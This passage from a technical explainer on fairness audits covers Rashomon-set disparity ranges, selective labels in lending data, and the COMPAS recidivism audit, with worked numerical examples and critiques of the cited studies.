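The smallest ξ that satisfies the first two constraints is the absolute disparity. The game now has three multipliers, one per constraint, and the difference between the first two determines which group's scores the next model should lower. The guarantee has the same form as Theorem 1, but the limit on the number of rounds is about 60% higher.

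Because mixtures of models are allowed, the two ends of the range also give the answer to this problem. If the ends have opposite signs, some mixture of the two end models has zero disparity and still meets the loss bound. If they have the same sign, the answer is the end nearer zero. The version with ξ finds the answer with one search instead of two.

### Practical settings and the least-squares shortcut

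For the COMPAS data, Coston and colleagues used 40 cutoffs and at most 500 rounds. Searches on 3,607 defendants averaged 7 to 24 minutes on a 2012 laptop, depending on the measure and which end of the range they wanted.

The theorem is uninformative at settings like these. Coston and colleagues set ν to 1/√n, or about 0.017, and λmax to √n/2, or about 30, when they looked for the lower end. With those values, the proven maximum is about 9 million rounds. The theorem gives no guarantee for a run that stops at the 500-round limit without meeting the stopping rule. Even if a run meets the rule, the returned model's loss on the training data could exceed the bound by as much as about 0.07. By comparison, a 1% tolerance is only about 0.001, because COMPAS's own loss was about 0.10. An auditor therefore has to measure the returned model's loss directly, as Coston and colleagues did.

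They also replaced step 2 with a shortcut from *Fair Regression*. With 40 cutoffs, the full classification problem for 3,607 people has 144,280 rows, while the shortcut needs one row per person. It finds the score that minimises each person's own total cost at the current λ, then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to those target scores. In the example with half the squared error, equal groups and λ = 25, the target is y − 0.08 in group A and y + 0.08 in group B, limited to values between 0 and 1. A borrower in A who repaid therefore has a target of 0.92 instead of 1, and a borrower in B who defaulted has a target of 0.08 instead of 0. But the target for a borrower in B who repaid is capped at 1 when it should be 1.08, so the regression raises scores in that group less than it should. With other loss functions, least squares also only approximates the shape of the cost curve.

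Agarwal and colleagues timed linear models on 1,000 records of law students. One call to the shortcut took 3.48 seconds, compared with 18.94 seconds for the full problem. With two calls per round, 500 rounds would take about an hour with the shortcut and more than five hours without it. The shortcuts mostly did as well as the full method. On a dataset of adult incomes, however, the earlier fair classification method did slightly but significantly better, and Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to the limitations of their shortcuts. Coston and colleagues found that the least-squares version generally performed well, but the loss in performance depended on the dataset and the measure of disparity.

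An inexact search tends to make the range look too narrow because it can miss models. If it returns a model with low disparity, the auditor can verify it by computing its loss and disparity, but if it returns none, such a model may still exist. The stopping rule cannot detect such a miss, because it uses the same inexact search to calculate what the first player could gain.

### Should an auditor count a mixture as an available alternative?

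If the models produce scores, the lender can usually avoid the lottery by giving every applicant a weighted average of the two scores, three-quarters from J and one-quarter from K. Each group's average score is the same as under the lottery, so the disparity is still 0.095. If the loss function is convex, as squared and logistic loss are, the loss is at most 0.101, because the loss of an average score is never more than the average of the losses. The averaged score may lie outside F, since the average of two logistic regressions is generally not a logistic regression, but it is still a fixed rule that the lender can test and run. The COMPAS audit used scores and a logistic loss, so an auditor could replace its mixtures with averaged scores.

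Yes-or-no decisions are harder, because the average of a "yes" and a "no" is not a decision. Randomisation can help. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which only two deterministic classifiers satisfy statistical parity, one always answering "yes" and the other always "no". Both have a loss of 1/2, while a randomised classifier that satisfies parity has a loss of 3/8. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) compared real predictors and found that, at a similar squared error, randomised regression models passed a statistical test of fairness more often than deterministic ones.

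The objections concern how a lottery treats people. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) points out that the same person may get different answers at different times, and that even a randomised classifier with 99% accuracy on each case will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. An applicant whom J refuses could keep applying until the lender happens to draw K. The lender could prevent this by fixing the draw for each person, but two similar applicants could still get opposite answers. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) adds that randomisation wastes information the decision maker already has and harms people only through bad luck. This criticism was aimed at methods that randomise decisions in one group to equalise error rates. It has less force against a mixture of J and K, because both models use the applicant's information and the draw matters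 only where they disagree, which is for at most 20.4% of people if their losses are error rates.

The mixture is good evidence that the loss bound does not require a disparity of 0.12, but weaker evidence that the lender had a usable alternative for yes-or-no decisions. An auditor who claims there was such an alternative should name a single model.

The search can miss the best single model. Suppose the class also contains a model M with a loss of 0.101 and a disparity of 0.10. M meets the bound and is fairer than J, but the algorithm never selects it, because at every λ either J or K has a lower L than M. An auditor who discarded the mixture and kept the best single model from the search would report J's disparity of 0.12. Agarwal and colleagues suggest in the 2018 paper that users who want a deterministic classifier try a range of values of λ and choose among the resulting models, but this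 would miss M for the same reason. If step 2 is exact, the auditor can still report that the lowest disparity of any single model within the bound lies between the mixture's 0.095 and J's 0.12.

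## What if outcomes are known only for some people?

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, so its records on refused applicants contain features and group membership but no outcome. Researchers call outcomes recorded in this way selective labels. They also arise in bail decisions, because courts observe misconduct before trial only among the defendants they release. FaiRS, as described so far, needs an outcome for every person.

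An auditor can measure a single model's statistical parity gap over all applicants without knowing their outcomes, because the gap compares average predictions, which require only features. The disparity range is harder to compute, even for statistical parity, because a model belongs to the Rashomon set only if its loss is at most ε, and loss depends on the missing outcomes. If the fairness measure is balance for the positive or negative class, the disparity itself also depends on those outcomes.

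Suppose group A has 100 applicants with strong credit files, of whom 90 would repay, and 100 with weak files, of whom 60 would repay. A model scores strong files 0.8 and weak files 0.4, so the average score among the 150 who would repay is 0.64. The bank funds everyone with a strong file and a random half of those with weak files. Its records then show 120 repaid loans, 90 from strong files and 30 from weak ones, with an average score of 0.70. If group B has the same mix of applicants and the bank funds all of them, B's average is 0.64. The records therefore show a gap of 0.06 between the groups, even though the average score among everyone who would repay is the same in both.

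The error can also hide a disparity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that zero disparity among accepted people does not imply zero disparity overall. The extreme case is equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. A lender that checks its approvals using only its borrowers will always find a rate of 100% for every group, because it approved everyone in that sample.

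### Two assumptions about who gets a loan

Let D be 1 if the bank funds an application and 0 if not. Coston and colleagues make two assumptions:

- **Independence:** D is independent of Y given X. Among applicants with identical recorded features, those who received loans and those who did not would repay at the same rate.
- **Positivity:** Pr(D = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs. Every kind of applicant has some chance of a loan. The paper prints "> 1", which is a misprint, since no probability exceeds 1.

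Together they allow an analyst to learn the repayment rate at each set of features, μ(x), from funded applicants alone:

μ(x) = E[Y | X = x] = E[Y | X = x, D = 1]

In the example, 30 of the 50 funded applicants with weak files repaid, so the analyst infers a rate of 60% for all 100.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. A bank that applies a strict rule to the recorded features satisfies independence, because applicants with the same file get the same decision. But it never lends to anyone below its cutoff, which violates positivity. If the bank funds only some of the applicants with a given file, something outside the file decided who got a loan. Independence still holds if that was a lottery, but it may fail if it was a loan officer's judgement.

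### Three treatments of the missing outcomes

Coston and colleagues compare three ways to prepare the data. *Known good-bad* uses only the funded cases, whose outcomes the lender knows. *Reject inference by extrapolation* keeps the known outcomes and fills in the others with estimates of μ(x) from a model fitted to funded cases. *Interpolation and extrapolation* uses those estimates for everyone, including people whose outcomes are known. With a perfect estimate of μ, the example gives these training outcomes:

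| Applicant | Known good-bad | Reject inference by extrapolation | Interpolation and extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong file, repaid | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Weak file, repaid | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weak file, defaulted | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weak file, refused | left out | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Replacing actual outcomes with estimates removes the element of chance in who repaid, but it also changes what a relative loss tolerance means. The model's average squared error in group A is 0.190 against the actual outcomes of all 200 applicants and 0.025 against μ, because the other 0.165 is noise that no model can remove. A relative tolerance of 1% therefore allows 0.0019 of extra loss against actual outcomes but only 0.00025 against μ, which is more than seven times stricter. An auditor who compares ranges across treatments should hold the absolute extra loss fixed.

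### Computing balance from estimated risks

Balance for the positive class requires the average prediction among people who would repay. With estimated outcomes such as 0.6, nobody can pick those people out. Coston and colleagues instead weight every applicant by the chance that they would repay. The derivation starts from the definition of a conditional average, where 1{Y = 1} equals 1 for people who would repay and 0 for the rest:

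E[f(X) | Y = 1, G = A] = E[f(X) × 1{Y = 1} | G = A] / Pr(Y = 1 | G = A)

Averaging first over people with the same features replaces the indicator with a probability, in both the numerator and the denominator:

= E[f(X) × Pr(Y = 1 | X, G = A) | G = A] / E[Pr(Y = 1 | X, G = A) | G = A]

If that probability equals μ(X), the result is:

E[f(X) | Y = 1, G = A] = E[f(X)μ(X) | G = A] / E[μ(X) | G = A]

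In the example, this gives (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6) / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.64, which is the correct figure. For the negative class, 1 − μ(X) replaces μ(X).

Besides independence and positivity, the last step requires that either X includes group membership or people with the same features repay at the same rate in both groups. Lenders often leave group membership out of the features used by the lending model f, but an auditor who has the group data can still include it when estimating μ.

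Theorem 2 of Coston and colleagues extends the guarantee of Theorem 1 to selective labels, but it assumes that the algorithm receives the true μ. In practice an analyst has only an estimate, and errors in it affect both the loss and the disparity. The theorem does not bound the effect of these errors, so the support for using estimates comes from experiments.

### The Commonwealth Bank experiment

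Coston and colleagues used 7,414 personal loan applications that new customers submitted to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. They counted a region as disadvantaged if it was in the worst-off quarter on an index from the national statistics bureau. Applicants from these regions submitted 21.7% of the applications but received only 19.7% of the funded loans.

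The real data could not show which method was right, because nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted. The researchers therefore used simulated data. They fitted two random forests, which average many decision trees, to a separately drawn sample. One estimated each applicant's chance of funding and the other the chance of default. The researchers then used these probabilities to draw a synthetic funding decision and outcome for every applicant. Each method could learn only from the outcomes of synthetically funded applicants, but the researchers could test it on everyone.

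For each of the three treatments, the benchmark was the linear model with the lowest loss, and FaiRS searched for the model with the smallest absolute gap in average predicted risk. The researchers also compared FaiRS with two other methods. The software package fairlearn, which implements the fair classification method that FaiRS adapts, was trained only on funded cases. Target-Fair Covariate Shift gives extra weight to funded applicants who resemble the wider pool and also penalises disparity. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer.

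When tested on all applicants, FaiRS with either form of extrapolation had smaller disparities than its benchmarks and about the same AUC. It also had smaller disparities than the reweighting method, which Coston and colleagues attribute to that method settling on a local optimum. Both extrapolation versions had a higher AUC than every model trained only on funded cases, and only one of those models, from fairlearn, had a smaller disparity. FaiRS trained only on funded cases reduced the disparity among funded applicants in the training data, but its disparity on the test data was larger than its benchmark's.

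Evaluating the models only on funded applicants understated the disparities of all the methods and overstated the AUC of the reweighting method and of the models trained on funded cases. The disparities probably appeared smaller because the funding decision had already screened out many high-risk applicants, so the two remaining groups looked more alike.

The simulation's design favoured extrapolation. The researchers drew decisions and outcomes separately given the features, so independence held by construction. They also used random forests to generate the outcomes and to estimate them. When fitting the default model, they sampled repaid loans much less often than defaults, so synthetic defaults were probably far more common than the real rate of 2%. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring unfunded applicants is harmful even when independence holds, but it doesn't test whether independence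 holds at a bank.

### A loan officer who knows more than the file

Suppose a loan officer talks to all of the 100 applicants in group A with weak files and funds the 50 who seem most reliable, instead of choosing 50 at random. Of these, 40 repay, while only 20 of the 50 refused applicants would have. The true repayment rate for all 100 is still 60%, but the rate among funded applicants is 80%, and extrapolation assigns that 80% to the refused applicants as well.

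Several estimates are now wrong. A model that correctly scores weak files 0.6 appears to have a higher loss than one that scores them 0.8, so the wrong models may enter the Rashomon set. The estimated average score among group A's repayers falls from 0.64 to 0.61, which creates a gap with group B, where the bank funded everyone. Group A's repayment rate also appears to be 85% instead of 75%. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formula for this last error. The bias in a group's estimated outcome rate is the group's rejection rate times the average prediction error among its rejected members, here 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10. The bias in the gap between two groups' estimated rates is the difference between their biases. Even if the predictions are equally wrong in both groups, this gap will be biased when the lender rejects one group more often.

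According to several studies, loan officers use such "soft information". A UCLA Anderson Review summary of research on remote and local lending describes how local officers' knowledge of employers, industries and neighbourhoods can turn a borderline refusal into an approval. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose officers make the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they collected and used more soft information.

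The most direct evidence comes from a bank experiment reported in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, by Agarwal and Bendavid. When the bank paid officers by loan volume, they relied more on the recorded data. The observable characteristics of approved loans did not change, but the default rate rose by 24% and the bank's default model no longer predicted defaults. The repayment rate among borrowers with the same recorded data therefore depended on how officers had selected them, which violates the independence assumption. Part of the rise in defaults may have come from the new applicants whom the officers recruited.

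Automating the approval would not fully solve the problem. In the Commonwealth Bank data, a loan counts as funded only if the applicant also accepts the offer. Applicants who decline may have a better offer from a competitor, which is not recorded in the data.

### Bounds when independence may fail

An auditor can replace independence with a limit on how badly it fails. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, define a confounding function δ(x), the difference in outcome rates between unselected and selected people with features x. (This δ is not the loss tolerance.) The overall rate is then:

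μ(x) = rate among selected people + Pr(D = 0 | X = x) × δ(x)

The analyst sets limits on δ(x), which imply limits on μ(x) and on a model's error rates. One option is to assume that unfunded applicants are at most Γ times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features. In the example, 20% of the funded applicants with weak files default. If Γ is 2 and unfunded applicants are at least as risky as funded ones, the default rate for all weak files lies between 20% and 30%. This interval excludes the true rate of 40%, because the unfunded applicants are three times as likely to default. With no assumption, the interval runs from 10% to 60%.

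An analyst can set these limits from other information instead of guessing them. A lender may know whether a refused applicant defaulted on a credit card, which is a proxy for the missing outcome. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, differences in the officers' approval rates also limit δ(x).

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 applications to the Commonwealth Bank. They compared an ordinary risk score with one that allowed for Γ = 2. If the bank funded the least risky third of applicants, switching scores would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications. They also found that, under independence, a benchmark score had a mean squared error of 0.169 for people with below-median incomes and 0.136 for people with higher incomes. The intervals for the two groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69, so anyone who doubts the gap has to argue that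 unfunded applicants could be at least that much more likely to default. The gap in AUC was small to begin with, and the two groups' intervals already overlapped at Γ = 1.25.

Bounds of this kind are too wide to determine which models belong to a Rashomon set. At Γ = 2, the benchmark's mean squared error over all applicants lies between 0.138 and 0.182, a range about 30 times as wide as the extra loss that a 1% tolerance would allow. But two models' intervals can overlap even when one model has the lower error whatever the missing outcomes are, because both models are scored on the same outcomes.

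### Alternatives that are better whatever the missing outcomes

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses this fact. It compares an existing yes-or-no rule with all possible rules based on the same features, and makes no assumption about why some outcomes are missing. It measures accuracy by the error rate in each group and fairness by the gap in selection rates, which does not depend on outcomes.

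The method counts each person with a missing outcome as having repaid if the existing rule accepts them and defaulted if it refuses them, which is the choice most favourable to that rule. The existing rule then makes no errors on these people, and an alternative makes one error each time it disagrees. Suppose that in one group an alternative makes 12 fewer errors on people with known outcomes and disagrees with the existing rule on 10 people with missing outcomes. The alternative then makes at least two fewer errors in total, however those 10 people would have behaved.

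If the existing rule can be beaten under this worst case, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has no larger selection gap, whatever the missing outcomes are. Such an alternative is stronger evidence against a lender than a FaiRS result that depends on independence. If the rule cannot be beaten in the worst case, the auditor learns only that some pattern of missing outcomes would leave it unbeaten. The result still assumes a version of positivity, because it requires known outcomes of both kinds, repaid and defaulted, at every combination of features. The October 2026 draft leaves statistical estimation for this worst-case check to later work.

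The same paper also covers the case where independence holds. Its method for that case works with any loss function and combines estimates of the chance of funding with estimates of the outcome, so that small errors in either largely cancel. The method handles the estimation error that Theorem 2 leaves out, and it supports a test for whether a fairer alternative exists.

### Learning from random decisions

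*Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) avoids the independence assumption by using the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City. Each judge sees similar defendants, but some judges release more of them. If a judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be the rate for all defendants. No such judge exists, so the paper estimates that rate by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. A conventional risk score was 2.5 percentage points (8%) higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The paper's method removed this gap. It also reduced mean squared error by 12.1%, because it corrected for the missing outcomes.

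They suggest using the approach for lending, but that would often require extrapolating further. Judges release most defendants, while the Commonwealth Bank funded fewer than half of its applicants, and even its most lenient officers might reject many.

A lender can also create the missing data by funding a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. If every kind of applicant has some chance of being picked, and those picked take the loans, both independence and positivity hold among the applicants in the lottery. Valdrighi and colleagues build a related idea into a learning algorithm that encourages the lender to explore. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of an algorithm given every outcome. A real lender would lose money on the extra defaults.

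## What did the audit of the COMPAS recidivism score show?

Coston and colleagues found that COMPAS had larger gaps between Black and white defendants than any model their search returned at about the same loss. They concluded that its disparate impact, the heavier burden it places on one group, was "unjustified". The evidence that fairer models exist is good. Two stronger findings are that COMPAS lies above the whole disparity range and that no model in the Rashomon set removes the balance gaps. Both depend on the model class and on how well the search worked.

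### The score and the Broward County records

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is software from Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a questionnaire, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain a defendant before trial.

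For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth. They defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets. Their dataset for two-year recidivism has 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again within two years.

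The reporters counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among people with a new arrest, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. Northpointe defended the score using other measures.

### The design and the ranges

Coston and colleagues used a model class of logistic regressions on a quadratic in age and number of prior offences, which can use the squares of these numbers as well as the numbers themselves. Race is not an input. The team split the records evenly into training and test data and searched for models whose training loss was at most 1% above that of COMPAS. The gaps below are the average score for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants, on a scale from 0 to 1.

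| Measure | Smallest gap | Largest gap | COMPAS | Standard error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 | about 0.018 |
| Balance for the positive class (new arrest) | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 | about 0.028 |
| Balance for the negative class (no new arrest) | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 | about 0.025 |

The last column gives an upper limit on each standard error, calculated from the group sizes. Each half of the data has roughly 1,850 Black and 1,230 white defendants, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. The true standard errors are smaller because most scores are not exactly 0 or 1.

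On every measure, COMPAS had a larger gap than even a model chosen to score Black defendants as high as possible relative to white defendants. The margin was 0.074 for statistical parity, 0.057 for the negative class, and only 0.031 for the positive class, where sampling error could account for much of the difference.

Both balance ranges also start above zero, which means that among people with the same recorded outcome, every model returned by these searches gave Black defendants a higher average score than white defendants. This is probably because age and criminal record differ between the groups even among people with the same outcome. If Black defendants with no new arrest have more prior offences than white defendants with no new arrest, a model that relies on prior offences will score them higher.

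### A conflict between the three ranges

The second finding cannot be right as it stands. A model's three gaps are linked by a simple identity:

parity gap = r₁ × positive-class gap + (1 − r₁) × negative-class gap + (r₁ − r₂) × s

Here r₁ and r₂ are the shares of Black and white defendants with a new arrest, 0.51 and 0.39. The last factor, s, is the average score of white defendants with a new arrest minus the average for white defendants without one. For COMPAS, the first two terms add up to 0.165, and the remaining 0.029 requires an s of about 0.24. That value is plausible, so the three COMPAS figures are consistent with each other.

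The smallest gaps are inconsistent with each other. If every model had balance gaps of at least 0.049 and 0.044, the first two terms would always add up to at least 0.047. The third term is positive for any model that gives white defendants with a new arrest a higher average score than those without one, so the parity gap of such a model could not fall below 0.047. But the search found a model with a parity gap of −0.060. To respect both balance minimums, that model would need an s of about −0.88, meaning it ranked white defendants almost perfectly backwards. It must instead have at least one balance gap below −0.06.

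The difference is too large to come from the split between training and test data. The most likely explanation is that the inexact least-squares shortcut missed models in at least one of the balance searches. It may also have missed models at the upper ends, so the true ranges could come closer to COMPAS or include it. The models with smaller gaps are still valid examples.

### Why COMPAS can lie outside a range based on its own loss

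COMPAS can lie outside the range because it does not belong to the model class. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that the questionnaire has more than 130 questions, and the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports Northpointe's objection that the public data lack several of the score's risk factors. A score with these extra inputs can have a gap that no model based on age and prior offences can reach at the same loss.

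If the model class contained COMPAS, COMPAS would be in the Rashomon set, because its loss is below the bound. The upper end of the range for statistical parity would then be at least 0.194, so COMPAS would no longer lie above the range. The set would still contain fairer models, because adding models to the class can only widen the range. A richer class might also bring the balance gaps to zero. A perfect predictor has no loss and no balance gap, so any minimum gap above zero comes from the limits of the features and the model's form.

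A larger δ also widens the range, so the finding that fairer models exist could fail only at a δ below 1%.

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, explored a richer class of models on the same 7,214 people: scoring systems that assign whole-number points to 27 yes-or-no features. Their solver counts actual errors and proves that it has found the ends of the range on the training data. They argue that earlier methods, including that of Coston and colleagues, understate the range by replacing the error rate with a smoother loss.

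Restricting the model further, to only a few terms, had a large effect. Langlade and colleagues set the tolerance as a percentage of the distance between the error of the best scoring system and the error of a rule that gives everyone the more common label. A scoring system needed at least 14 terms (features or constants with non-zero points) to stay within a 1% tolerance, but only five to stay within 20%. Every five-term system within the 20% tolerance predicted reoffending more often for African-American defendants than for everyone else, by at least 18.7 percentage points on average across training samples. An auditor who considered only these short systems would call a large gap unavoidable, although allowing more terms widened the range of possible gaps.

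They also compared two classes of models on credit card data from Taiwan, measuring the gap between men and women in predicted default. At the 1% tolerance, the gap ranged from −0.160 to 0.059 for scoring systems with up to 15 terms, and from −0.279 to 0.193 for decision diagrams (flowcharts whose branches can merge) with up to seven decision points. Both classes used the same training samples, but each had its own loss bound.

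These results do not show where COMPAS would fall in a richer class of models. Langlade and colleagues measured the tolerance from their own best model, not COMPAS, and they trained on samples of only 500 people. Small samples let a flexible model fit noise more easily, so some of the width of the range may not hold for new defendants.

### Average scores and cutoffs

ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men with COMPAS scores of 8 to 10 reoffended within two years, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new arrest. This matters because a gap in average scores depends on how spread out the scores are. Moving every COMPAS score halfway towards 0.5 would keep the defendants in the same order but halve all three gaps, to 0.097, 0.078 and 0.087, each of which is inside the published range.

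The loss would also change, so the ranges would need recalculating. But a court that moved its cutoff in the same way would make the same decisions. Part of COMPAS's excess may therefore reflect the scale of its scores rather than a greater tendency to rank Black defendants as riskier. An auditor can test this by first converting each score into the observed rearrest rate among people with that score.

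The ranges also aren't directly comparable to the false positive rates that made COMPAS controversial. At a cutoff of 5, those rates differed by 21 percentage points between Black and white defendants. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. The audited gap of 0.174 also covers only people with no new arrest, but it is a difference in average scores, so it does not determine the gap in false positive rates at any cutoff.

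Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, call the choice of cutoff in such comparisons arbitrary. They note that psychologists usually assess risk tools across the full range of scores, which supports the use of averages. But cutoffs still matter in practice because, according to Northpointe's own guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. Where a court acts on these categories, the auditor should calculate the range for predictions at the cutoff the court uses.

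### Missing outcomes and arrests as a measure of crime

These records also have selective labels, because police can rearrest only people who are out of jail. The two-year file includes people who spent at least two years outside jail and prison or were rearrested sooner, so it leaves out defendants who spent long periods in custody and had no new arrest. Because Broward County uses COMPAS when deciding whom to release, the score may have influenced who is missing. Bao and colleagues warn that racial disparities in detention can make the remaining sample unrepresentative. The extrapolation that Coston and colleagues used for loans would work here only if judges relied only on the recorded features.

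Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, because police do not catch everyone who reoffends. Bao and colleagues argue that these errors are related to race because police patrol some areas more than others. Suppose 40 of every 100 people in each group reoffend, but police arrest 36 of the 40 Black reoffenders and only 24 of the 40 white ones. A model can then lower its loss by giving Black defendants higher scores, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. That model would be more likely to meet the loss bound, which might exclude a model that predicts actual offending better.

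Using new arrests to measure reoffending also changes what the balance measures mean. In this example, 16 of the 76 white people without a new arrest have reoffended, compared with 4 of the 64 Black people. A model with equal average scores for these two groups would be scoring them alike despite their different rates of reoffending. The direction of the error in the real audit is unknown, because nobody has a record of all the crimes.

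In their study of the Catalan prison tool, Singh and Castillo counted someone as a recidivist if the person returned to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release, rather than using arrests. Convictions, like arrests, can reflect unequal policing, but they require more evidence. To label more than 17,500 releases, they turned the legal rules into an algorithm and corrected it until its labels matched those of sentencing researchers. Using 43 features, they found scoring systems within their 1% tolerance whose error rates differed by at most about 5 percentage points between any two groups on later releases.

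Barenstein found a mistake in the Broward file. The reporters had applied the two-year follow-up rule only to people without a new arrest, so they kept 998 people with new arrests who had entered the data too late for two full years of follow-up. Removing them lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate stays the same, and the false negative rate changes little.

This mistake can affect the audit more than it affects those rates, because average loss depends on how many people have each outcome. Coston and colleagues trained on 3,607 people, exactly half of the uncorrected file, so their data appear to include the extra cases. Removing those cases would change the losses of both COMPAS and the alternatives. The audit's result might stay the same, but someone would have to rerun the search to find out. The reporters also found errors in matching scores to criminal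 records in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

### Was the disparity unjustified?

The audit is strong evidence that COMPAS could have performed as well with a smaller racial gap. Models with only two inputs performed about as well on these records and had smaller gaps in average scores. The main doubt about this comparison concerns the scale of the COMPAS scores, and an auditor could settle it with the conversion described above.

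"Unjustified" is a broader claim. It assumes that predicting new arrests is the right goal and that average loss covers everything a court may legitimately want from the score. The legal standard is a separate matter. A replacement score with a smaller gap could also leave the gap in detention unchanged if it didn't change judges' decisions. Bao and colleagues note that many judges ignore recommendations from risk tools, and that some studies suggest judges depart from them more often for Black defendants than for white defendants.

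Bao and colleagues advise researchers not to use COMPAS data as a generic test of new fairness methods, as many experiments have done, because they fear readers will mistake the results for findings about criminal justice. This criticism applies only partly to Coston and colleagues. They used the data to demonstrate a method, but they were also auditing COMPAS itself, and records from a county that used COMPAS are relevant to that audit. Their result still covers only one county and people scored in two years.

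### The steps of a range-based audit

Auditors of other models can follow the same procedure, with some checks that the COMPAS case suggests:

1. Define the outcome, the groups and the population. Find out whose outcomes are missing, and correct known errors in the records.
2. Choose a measure of disparity that fits how people use the model: average scores if they consider the whole score, or rates at the cutoff if a cutoff determines the decision.
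3. Calculate the benchmark's loss and disparity on this population. If its scores are not probabilities, convert them first.
4. Choose the model class and several values of δ before seeing any results. Include the features that the benchmark uses, as far as the data allow.
5. Search the training data for the models with the smallest and largest disparity within each loss bound.
6. Measure the loss of every returned model on the test data, along with all the disparity measures and their standard errors. Calculating all the measures for each model exposes conflicts like the one between the COMPAS ranges.
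7. Compare the benchmark with the range. If a returned model has clearly less disparity and meets the loss bound on the test data, report that model as the evidence. If the benchmark is near the lower end, report only that this class offers little improvement.
8. Repeat the search with a richer class and, where possible, a different measure of the outcome. Report which findings change.

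## How wide is the range in practice?

The range can be tens of percentage points wide, even among models that make the same number of errors on the training data. But models near its ends can be extremely rare, so a developer who trains a few accurate models may see very little of it. Much of the evidence comes from methods other than FaiRS, some of which find the ends exactly.

### Exact optimisation

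Langlade and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a scoring system, one variable per person is 1 if the model misclassifies them and 0 otherwise. Other variables represent the points for each feature, which can take 15 permitted values. A general-purpose solver first finds the fewest errors that any system can make. It then finds the smallest and largest gaps among systems that make at most that many errors plus the tolerance.

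There are more than 10²⁵ possible scoring systems for the credit card data from Taiwan, too many to try one by one. The solver divides them into subsets and discards a subset when it can prove that nothing in it is better than the best system found so far. When no subset is left, the solver has found the exact end of the range for that sample.

The table gives the ends of the range for the Taiwanese data, averaged over five random training samples of 500 people. Each figure is the share of men predicted to default minus the share of women, so a negative value is unfavourable to women. The tolerance is again a percentage of the gap between the best model's error and the error from always predicting the more common label.

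| Tolerance | Scoring systems, up to 15 terms | Scoring systems, up to 9 terms | Decision diagrams, up to 7 decision points | Decision diagrams, up to 4 decision points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.160 to 0.059 | no such model | −0.279 to 0.193 | −0.272 to 0.181 |
| 5% | −0.185 to 0.077 | −0.098 to −0.017 | −0.280 to 0.200 | −0.273 to 0.197 |
| 10% | −0.215 to 0.120 | −0.124 to −0.009 | −0.310 to 0.229 | −0.292 to 0.202 |
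| 20% | −0.236 to 0.137 | −0.176 to 0.053 | −0.330 to 0.244 | −0.312 to 0.215 |

These tolerances are much stricter than they look. About 22% of the people in the dataset defaulted, so predicting that nobody will default has an error rate of about 22%. One scoring system that met the 20% tolerance had an error rate of 15.8% on its training sample, which implies that the best system's error rate was at least 14%. The gap between the best system and predicting no defaults is therefore at most about 8 percentage points, and 1% of that gap is 0.08 points. In a sample of 500 people, one error is 0.2 points, so the 1% tolerance allowed no extra errors, and the range from −0.160 to 0.059 came from scoring systems that tied for the fewest errors. Even the 10% tolerance allowed a loss of less than one point of training accuracy.

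Langlade and colleagues conclude from the nine-term results that discrimination against women is "certifiably inevitable" for such short systems at tolerances of up to 10%. The averages in the table support this, but not every sample does. At the 10% tolerance, the upper end of the range averaged −0.009 across the five samples, with a standard deviation of 0.108. That is too large for five negative values with that average, so in at least one sample a nine-term system predicted default more often for men.

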